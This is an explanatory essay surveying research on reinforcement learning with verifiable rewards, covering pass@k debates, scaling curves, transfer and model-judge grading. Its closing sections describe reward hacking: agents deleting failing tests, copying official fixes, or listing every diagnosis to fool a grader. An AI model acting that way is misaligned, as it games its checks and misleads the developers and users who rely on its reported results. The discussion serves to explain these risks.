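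The successes come from similar kinds of work. Each attempt takes little computing: a self-play game needs almost none, and three hours is not much for a theorem. Something outside the model can check an attempt exactly, or at least score it consistently. The goal is also clear before the work starts, although stating it precisely can take experts weeks, as with Yang–Mills. A failed proof harms nobody, so a system can fail at 3,600 problems out of 4,000 and still produce a historic month of mathematics. That failure rate would be unacceptable in surgery or diplomacy, where mistakes can harm people.

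Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would cover a lot of valuable work, including much of programming and engineering, but leave out many of the tasks in any broad definition of superintelligence. So far, AI has shown superhuman ability in particular domains.

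## Whether the training creates ability or brings out what the model already had

Researchers have tried to measure what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) contributes by comparing the same model before and after training, but they disagree about how to interpret the results. Some think RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Others think the model could already solve them occasionally, and the training only makes the right answers more likely. If the second group is right, RLVR alone could not take a model far past its starting point.

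Most of these comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 1% of the time has a chance of $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%, of failing 256 times in a row. Its pass@256 is therefore about 92%. In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ answers would include at least one of them:

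$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Averaged over many problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When $k$ is large, pass@k is roughly the share of problems within the model's reach.

### How the untrained model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did much better. With more attempts, the starting models improved faster, and they generally overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

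The gap widened as training went on. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

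On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, the same starting model solved 23 at least once. A different trained version of it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. By this measure, the answers looked much like ones the starting model already tended to give, though two problems are a small sample.

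Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve. Training reinforces the correct answers that the model happens to produce, so common solutions become more frequent and rare ones less frequent. They contrast this with Go, where programs discover new strategies. There are far more possible texts than possible moves, and when a language model produces text it would normally be unlikely to write, the result is mostly nonsense and earns no reward. Training a model to copy a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested. They suggest that longer reinforcement learning or better exploration might achieve more.

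Even if they are right, making existing answers more likely can achieve a lot. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 98%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but it almost never completed the whole proof. Such training doesn't help with a proof that needs a step the model never takes.

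### Lucky guesses and longer training

Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model with its trained version, using a smaller model to check each solution several times, and read some of the hardest cases themselves.

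On ordinary pass@k, the starting model again caught up with the trained model. When the reasoning was also checked, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was clearest on the 2025 questions, which came out after the starting model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier problem sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

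But lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read their starting model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They also saw the starting model catch up in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more likely, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But that would be true even if the starting model already produced the sound reasoning occasionally.

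Another reply is that the training runs were too short. A 2025 project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and uncovered solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. The number of steps is probably not the main reason for ProRL's result, because pass@256 in the table above kept falling as training continued. ProRL also used more varied tasks and took measures to stop the model's answers from becoming too alike. Even so, Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

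### Learning to combine skills

A model could also gain a new ability by combining old ones. Researchers test this with artificial tasks, so that they know exactly what the model has practised. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a design by Yuan and colleagues with 24 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way. Problems get harder as the model has to apply more functions in a row.

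Several experiments of this kind found real gains. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model learned single skills by imitation and then practised combinations through RL. On a zero-shot test, where memorised patterns are little help, it scored 37%, compared with 10% for a model that had imitated worked combinations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve larger problems than they had trained on and use arrangements of operations they had not practised, though some arrangements remained hard.

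What a model practises strongly affects what it gains from RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions clearly improved performance on such sequences, while RL on single insertions and deletions helped little or not at all. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on the separate skills they had trained on, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

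*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reported more success in combining methods, in programs that simulate moving objects. This may be because a programmer can often join two pieces of code directly, whereas joining two mathematical methods may take a new idea. In these programs too, the models' scores stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

The starting model also has to succeed occasionally. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone never got a model above 3% on chains of four string functions. After a warm-up on worked examples of combinations, the model scored about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%.

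In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied which methods a 1.5-billion-parameter model used. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled number names and two ways to solve each problem, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50 to 60% on harder problems, however long RL continued. A model that had learned both, but at first chose between them at random, got above 95% because RL taught it which method suited which problem. RL also made the model better at carrying out the methods it had, but no new method appeared.

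These results conflict less than they seem to. RL can train a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't reliably manage before, if the model practises combining them and sometimes gets it right. None of these experiments shows RL producing a method from skills that the model lacked.

### Newer evidence from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%, so more practice on it can't raise the score. The practice still narrows the range of the model's answers, which can put other problems out of reach. In the paper's main run, on a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on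 two difficult tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Under GRPO the model learns nothing from such a group, but they gave each wrong answer a score of −1, so training still made those answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests. The fall that Yue and colleagues measured is therefore at least partly due to how developers choose problems, which they can change. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues for ordering problems so that the model can work up to ones it never solves at first.

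Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, they mostly saw the familiar fall in success when many attempts are allowed. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On another test, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change.

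They also grouped the 14-billion-parameter model's answers by method. Training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. For one question, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. A method's absence from 16 answers doesn't prove it was new to the model, since a method the model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model chooses each of its existing methods can raise or lower pass@k.

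Studies of the models' internal workings don't settle the question either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training, found no improvement in its internal ability to recognise reasoning mistakes, and concluded that the knowledge was there from the start. But the model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues usually saw a fall. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour.

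All these before-and-after comparisons used fairly small models. Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the largest being about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-R1. Bangera and Gupta, like Krishnamurthy and colleagues, based similar conclusions on models with only 1 to 1.5 billion. RL may well do more for a larger model, because it has more skills to combine and occasionally succeeds on harder problems. The AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 were far stronger, but nobody has published how often the same models would have found those proofs before RL.

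### How much a right-or-wrong score can teach

RL also gives a model very little information per attempt. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and only 0.08 bits at 1%, because another failure adds little information when a model nearly always fails.

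Dwarkesh Patel compares how many bits per sample a model gets from a score and from text, which supplies the right answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of 1%, seeing it provides $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the score. Patel thinks this explains why RLVR seems only to bring out existing abilities. If the starting model almost never succeeds, it has almost nothing to learn from.

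The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information than training on text does for the same amount of computing. Late in its training on text, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single bit, or a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour or two.

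Ord and Patel both acknowledge that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use, whereas the score in RL shows directly whether the model did the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives this as its main explanation for why RL works, and points out that RL can bring large gains in as few as ten steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers provides far more information per token than RL, yet works less well. The essay concedes that RL provides too few bits to teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often begin with "mid-training" on text that resembles the target task, until the model succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

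The right-or-wrong scores on the 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek's R1-Zero gave in training carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, yet its AIME accuracy rose about fivefold. This is easier to explain if the model already had most of the skills, since choosing one of 1,024 known methods takes only 10 bits. Training with so few bits could still produce new strategies, though. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with at most one bit from the result of each game, although its search also gave it guidance on every move.

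### Whether the scaling curves have a ceiling

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much a model would improve with more RL. Letting a model think 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much.

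Scaling up RL was still worth the money early on, because RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on learning from text, another tenfold increase in RL makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Ord judged in October 2025 that xAI had reached that point with its model Grok 4, that other companies were close, and that RL training was nearing its effective limit.

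Progress did not slow in the following year, which brought perfect Olympiad scores and hundreds of new theorems. The companies haven't disclosed how much of this came from RL, better starting models or longer thinking. But Ord's warning that developers might no longer be able to turn more computing into more intelligence now looks much too pessimistic.

Khatri and colleagues measured the effect of more RL directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted this curve to a model's accuracy on new problems of the kind it was training on:

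$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the accuracy at the start, $R_C$ is the accuracy after an amount of computing $C$, and $A$ is the level the curve approaches but never passes. The model has made half its total gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B=2$, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. In the longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the accuracy over the next 50,000.

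The curve predicts a ceiling, but only for a fixed model, set of problems and training method. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison of methods, their own method, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%. In an earlier experiment, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model alone raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it, as did dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computing.

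Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so any accuracy curve must level off, even if the model would keep improving on harder problems. These curves measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether the model is becoming able to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cheng and colleagues derive two approximations for parts of a training run, an S-shaped curve and a straight line that rises by the same amount with each doubling of computing. The fitted curves predicted later results better for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others.

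## Carrying the gains over to work that cannot be checked automatically

A model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove may still give poor legal advice or plan a project badly. Even if RLVR creates new ability in mathematics, it leads to general superintelligence only if the gains reach work that no program can grade exactly. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where beyond mathematics and programming developers can grade hard answers automatically, and how much gains in the graded areas improve performance in everything else.

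The more kinds of work developers can grade automatically, the less they need gains in one field to spill over into others. If the spillover were complete, they could train on mathematics alone. Toner guessed that developers would find automatic graders for some more fields, though only for a small share of what people want from AI, and that the spillover would be strong enough to train a model in each of the other fields with a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples.

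### What makes work easy to grade

A question can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. Toner's example is whether a certain series of reactions will produce a certain chemical. It either will or it won't, but someone has to go into a laboratory to find out. A poem that must meet set constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check many such constraints instantly. (Whether the poem is any good is another matter.)

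In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. He says training works best when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon meets all five conditions. Proposing a new diet falls far short of them, because it takes seconds but testing the diet takes years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also treats ease of checking as the best predictor of which jobs a neural network can learn to do extremely well.

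Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. Reading a program to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can grade thousands of attempts. Much of the practical work on Toner's question about graders is this kind of preparation.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also points out that hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular, so the evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Language models also learned to hold a conversation and write decent prose mostly by predicting text, without a verifier. Wei's claim is more convincing as an account of where RL helps most than as a limit on what AI can learn.

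### What Amodei is confident about

Early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he saw a 90% chance of his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existing within ten years. Amodei expected AI to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years. His one remaining fundamental doubt, which he called small, was about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

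Amodei was almost certain that a reliable path exists to tasks that cannot be checked automatically, because Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" to them from tasks that can. Patel objected that if models really generalised, it should matter much less whether a task can be checked, since people get good at both kinds. Amodei answered that generalisation is a matter of degree. He worries about a scenario in which AI masters every task that can be checked and many, but not all, of the others.

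Amodei compares RL with the early history of text prediction. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He argues that RL, which started with mathematics contests and is now spreading to many other tasks, should also come to generalise broadly. The comparison is encouraging, but variety is harder to get in RL. The web supplied GPT-2's varied text with little extra work, whereas every new RL task needs its own grader. Amodei's hope for broader generalisation therefore depends partly on developers finding graders for many more kinds of work.

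### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Cheng and colleagues measured transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that the model did not train on. They used RL to train two models, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion, on 48,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained each model to copy 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. These are some of the scores, in percent:

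| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen after RL | Qwen after copying | Gemma, original | Gemma after RL | Gemma after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
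| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

After RL on mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Qwen gained 3.4 points on average and Gemma gained 0.9, but most of that came from CoQA, where the score depends on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A model can raise that score a lot just by learning to answer briefly. Without CoQA, Qwen gained 0.5 points on average and Gemma lost 1.1.

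Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its planning score further, from 66.1% to 72.1%, but its score for following instructions fell from 59.6% to 56.7%. Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which RL strengthens whatever strategies work across the training problems. In this model, the score on another task rises if the task needs the same strategies, and falls if training has crowded out the ones it needs.

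*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported much stronger transfer. After RL on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average on twelve tests of general reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Oddly, the model gained more outside mathematics than in it.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the original model scored 9.2%, about what random guessing would get, and the trained model scored 45.7%. But *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reported 45.3% for the same original model on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions. The original model could probably already answer about as many questions correctly, but didn't give its answers in a form that Hou and colleagues' scoring program could read. MMLU-Pro and two other tests with similarly large jumps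 account for about 8 of the 10 points of average gain. The gain was 3.5 points on a Chinese exam and 0.1 on a test of reasoning about flight bookings.

Formatting can also exaggerate losses. After training to copy worked solutions, both of Cheng and colleagues' models scored exactly zero on HaluEval, which asks yes-or-no questions. A model that had only forgotten things would still guess right about half the time, so these models had probably stopped giving a plain yes or no.

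### Whether RL transfers better than copying

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, an influential 2025 comparison, found that RL on mathematics helped with other tasks, while training on worked solutions often lowered performance on tasks that don't involve reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) is less favourable to both methods, reporting that they are less effective on tasks that don't involve reasoning than on mathematics, though RL's drop is smaller. It also found that RL's gains outside mathematics are limited. Cheng and colleagues' results mostly fit this pattern. Training on worked solutions lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's on 10, even though it raised Qwen's AIME score far more than RL did.

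Hou and colleagues argue that such comparisons put copying at an unfair disadvantage, because RL makes eight attempts at each problem while a typical set of worked solutions contains one correct answer per problem. When they gave the copying model as many answers as RL had generated, about 138,000, it did about as well as the RL model on general reasoning. Roughly 98,000 of those answers were wrong, but they may have helped because a solution with a wrong final answer often contains sound steps. When 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one, the copying model did slightly better than the RL model.

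The larger sets helped partly because they contained more rare solution methods, which the trained models then used more often on general reasoning tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) attributes some of the weak transfer from copying in earlier work to stopping training too soon. Transfer thus seems to depend on practising a wide variety of methods for long enough, and RL is one way to get that practice. RL is still needed, though, because Hou and colleagues' best data came mostly from a model already trained with RL, and the most capable models have no stronger model to copy.

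Transfer also depends on the text a model was trained on before RL. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports that fields which are rare in that text, such as abstract logic, gain very little from RL in other fields. If that holds for larger models, RL on mathematics should help more with law and medicine, which have been written about extensively, than with skills that people rarely write down.

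### Evidence from professional work

All the tests in these experiments have an answer key, so the experiments show transfer only from one gradable area to another. To measure transfer to work without an answer key, someone has to grade that work another way, usually by paying experts to review it.

The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects that people were really paid to do. According to Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, AI agents could automate only about 2.5% of that work. This figure is from early 2026 at the latest, so it is a poor guide to the much stronger agents of December. It does show how far apart exams and jobs can be, because models of that time already did very well on contest mathematics. Scale AI also reports that 70 to 80% of failures by agents that work with images came from misreading the image. Better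 reasoning would not have fixed those failures. (The company sells training data and has an interest in finding gaps that more data could fill.)

More recent evidence comes from forecasting, which requires judgment about politics and economics and where the answers may take months to arrive. In Metaculus's comparisons, professional forecasters were far ahead of the best bots in 2025 but nearly tied with them in the summer of 2026. The AI Futures Project's estimate for September 2026 also had AI choosing research directions about as well as a median researcher, and those choices can't be checked quickly either. AI has clearly improved at work that is hard to grade, but the best people were still ahead in both cases.

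It is unclear how much of these improvements came from spillover. A developer can train a model directly on forecasting by grading its answers to old questions whose outcomes are known. Toner ran into the same problem with OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had used RL on browsing tasks, but Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a way to grade those tasks at scale or earlier training on mathematics and code had made them easy to learn.

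### Rubrics and model judges

If spillover is weak or unpredictable, developers can try to grade more kinds of work. The most flexible grader is a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. To make its scores more consistent, developers often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. Suppose the task is to answer a person who reports chest pain. An invented rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for not presenting a guess as a diagnosis, and 2 for asking about other symptoms. The model in training writes several answers, and the judge decides for each answer which criteria it meets. The reward is the share of the points that the answer earns:

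$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets the first two criteria gets 0.8. Training then proceeds as it would with an exact verifier.

A judge can be useful even if it couldn't do the task itself. Toner compares this with a person who can't design a logo but can easily tell professional logos from amateur ones. Some work, though, is harder to check than to do. For example, checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

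The rubric has gaps, and anything missing from it doesn't affect the score, so a model can get full marks for chest-pain advice that meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous drug. Scale AI addresses this by changing the rubric during training. A model compares several answers, looks for differences in quality that the current criteria miss, and turns them into new criteria. According to the talk, these changing rubrics worked better than fixed ones written by people and reduced reward hacking among high-scoring answers, where a fixed list can no longer distinguish good answers from those that only meet the criteria.

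### Judging against a reference answer

Judging an answer is much easier with an expert's answer to compare it with. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to extend RLVR to subjects such as medicine, law, economics and psychology. The usual verifier applies fixed rules, for example by checking whether the reference text appears in the answer. By their count, only 60.3% of mathematics problems and 45.4% of questions from a wider range of subjects have a single number as the answer, which rules can check reliably.

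Their college-level questions came from a collection of 638,000 multiple-choice items from Chinese exams, which they turned into open questions by removing the wrong options. They used 30,000 of these for training in the main experiments. The judge receives the question, the expert's answer and the last line of the model's answer, and outputs whether the two answers match. The reward can be this verdict (1 for a match, 0 for none) or the probability that the judge assigns to a match, so unclear cases can earn partial credit. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 such verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter model.

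With the small judge supplying the reward, a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on the college questions from 15.0% to 31.2%. That put it 8.6 points ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model, which had no such training. The published version also reports improvements on seven tests unlike the training data. The first version, from 2025, compares the judge with fixed rules as the number of training questions grows. Su and colleagues give these accuracies in percent:

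| Training questions | Mathematics, fixed rules | Mathematics, model judge | College subjects, fixed rules | College subjects, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

More training with fixed rules eventually made the model worse, even at mathematics. One plausible reason is that the rules don't reward correct answers worded differently from the answer key, so the model learns to guess the key's wording. The judge avoids much of this problem.

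The gains are probably real but may be smaller than they look. The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the small judge also marked the tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce answers that this model marks as correct. The verdicts of GPT-4o, a model from another company, closely matched its own, which reduces this concern. A score of 35% still means that nearly two-thirds of the answers were wrong, and answering a law exam is only a small part of practising law.

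### Using the model's own probabilities

Yu and colleagues' method, RLPR, does without a judge. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to a question. The training software removes the answer, puts the expert's reference answer in its place, and reads off how probable the model finds each token of the reference after its own reasoning. If the reasoning was good, the right answer should look likely. The reward is

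$$\hat r=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;r-r')\bigr),\qquad r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in a reference answer of $n$ tokens, and $r'$ is the same average when the model does no reasoning first. Subtracting $r'$ stops the model from earning a reward for answers it could have guessed straight away. If the average probability is 0.35 without reasoning and 0.80 with it, the reward is 0.45.

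Averaging the probabilities works better than multiplying them because a product is much more sensitive to one unexpected word. Suppose a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, where the first is low perhaps because the model gave a synonym a higher probability. If that first probability rises to 0.05, the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. The cube root of the product, which puts it on the same scale as the average, rises from 0.18 to 0.32.

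Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. Its average on four general tests rose from 44.9 to 56.1. The same training with fixed rules reached 54.7, and a rival system with a trained model judge reached 54.8. But the ordinary assistant version of the same model already scored 52.2, so much of the gain was available without any of these methods. Although the training contained no mathematics questions, the trained model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 63.0% to 78.0%, so gains can evidently transfer from other subjects to mathematics as well as from mathematics to other subjects.

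Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method, VeriFree, in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*. It trains the model directly to make the reference answer more probable. They report that it matches or beats training with a model judge, uses less computing and removes the risk that the model learns to fool the judge. When Yu and colleagues tried VeriFree on their own model, the model scored only 52.6 on the general tests, below the system with a judge. Researchers seldom tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better.

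Both methods need a reference answer for every question, as Su and colleagues' judge does. If an expert wrote the reference answer, a better answer looks like a mistake and gets little reward. These methods can spread careful reasoning to many more subjects, but they share the main weakness of learning by imitation, because they reward agreement with whoever wrote the reference. References that come from experiments or later events avoid this problem, since the result of a drug trial doesn't depend on what any expert expected, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

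Yang and colleagues describe methods that need no reference, such as rewarding the answer the model gives in most of its attempts. This works if the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, but if it makes the same mistake most of the time, the reward reinforces that mistake.

### How small checking errors become large ones

A grader that is wrong only 2% of the time sounds good enough, but on hard problems it can produce mostly wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 1% of its answers to a problem right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts the 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. In general, if a share $p$ of answers are right and the checker accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are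 right is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With the same checker, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 98% when the model gets half its answers right, and less than 5% when it gets one in a thousand right. A developer who tests a checker only on easy problems will therefore overestimate how reliable it is on hard ones. The checker's errors do the most damage on problems that the model rarely solves, and these are the problems that could take the model beyond human level.

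The damage also depends on how the developer uses the accepted answers. If the next model learns by copying them, two-thirds of its training examples are wrong. Random errors do less harm in RL, because the checker always rewards a right answer but rewards any given wrong one only one time in fifty. On average, training still moves towards the right answers, but slowly and noisily. In a group of 16 answers, there is a 27% chance that the checker accepts at least one wrong answer, but only a 15% chance that the group contains a right one.

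Checking errors are much more harmful when they follow a pattern. Suppose the 2% of wrong answers that pass all use the same trick, such as listing every plausible diagnosis so that the right one appears somewhere. The trick then earns a reward every time, as right answers do, and starts out twice as common as they are. If training makes both more likely in the same proportion, the model ends up with a perfect score but is right only a third of the time.

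Adding another checker helps if the two make different mistakes. If two checkers each accept 2% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.04% of wrong answers, and 96% of the answers they both accept will be right. But two language models trained on similar text will often accept the same wrong answer, and if their errors are identical, the extra checker adds nothing. Yang and colleagues warn that such shared errors become more likely as the reward depends less on evidence from outside the models.

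### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. A programming agent can delete the tests that its code fails, or find the official fix in a project's history and copy it. When another model judges the answers, sounding confident may be enough to get a high score. Training makes the problem worse. Over millions of attempts, a model is likely to stumble on any weakness in the grader, and once a trick has earned a reward, training makes it more common. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used model judges for only 400 steps of R1's training.

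Updating the judge during training can help, but it risks letting the model and the judge adapt to each other. Yang and colleagues describe how scores then keep rising while performance on independent tests stays flat or falls.

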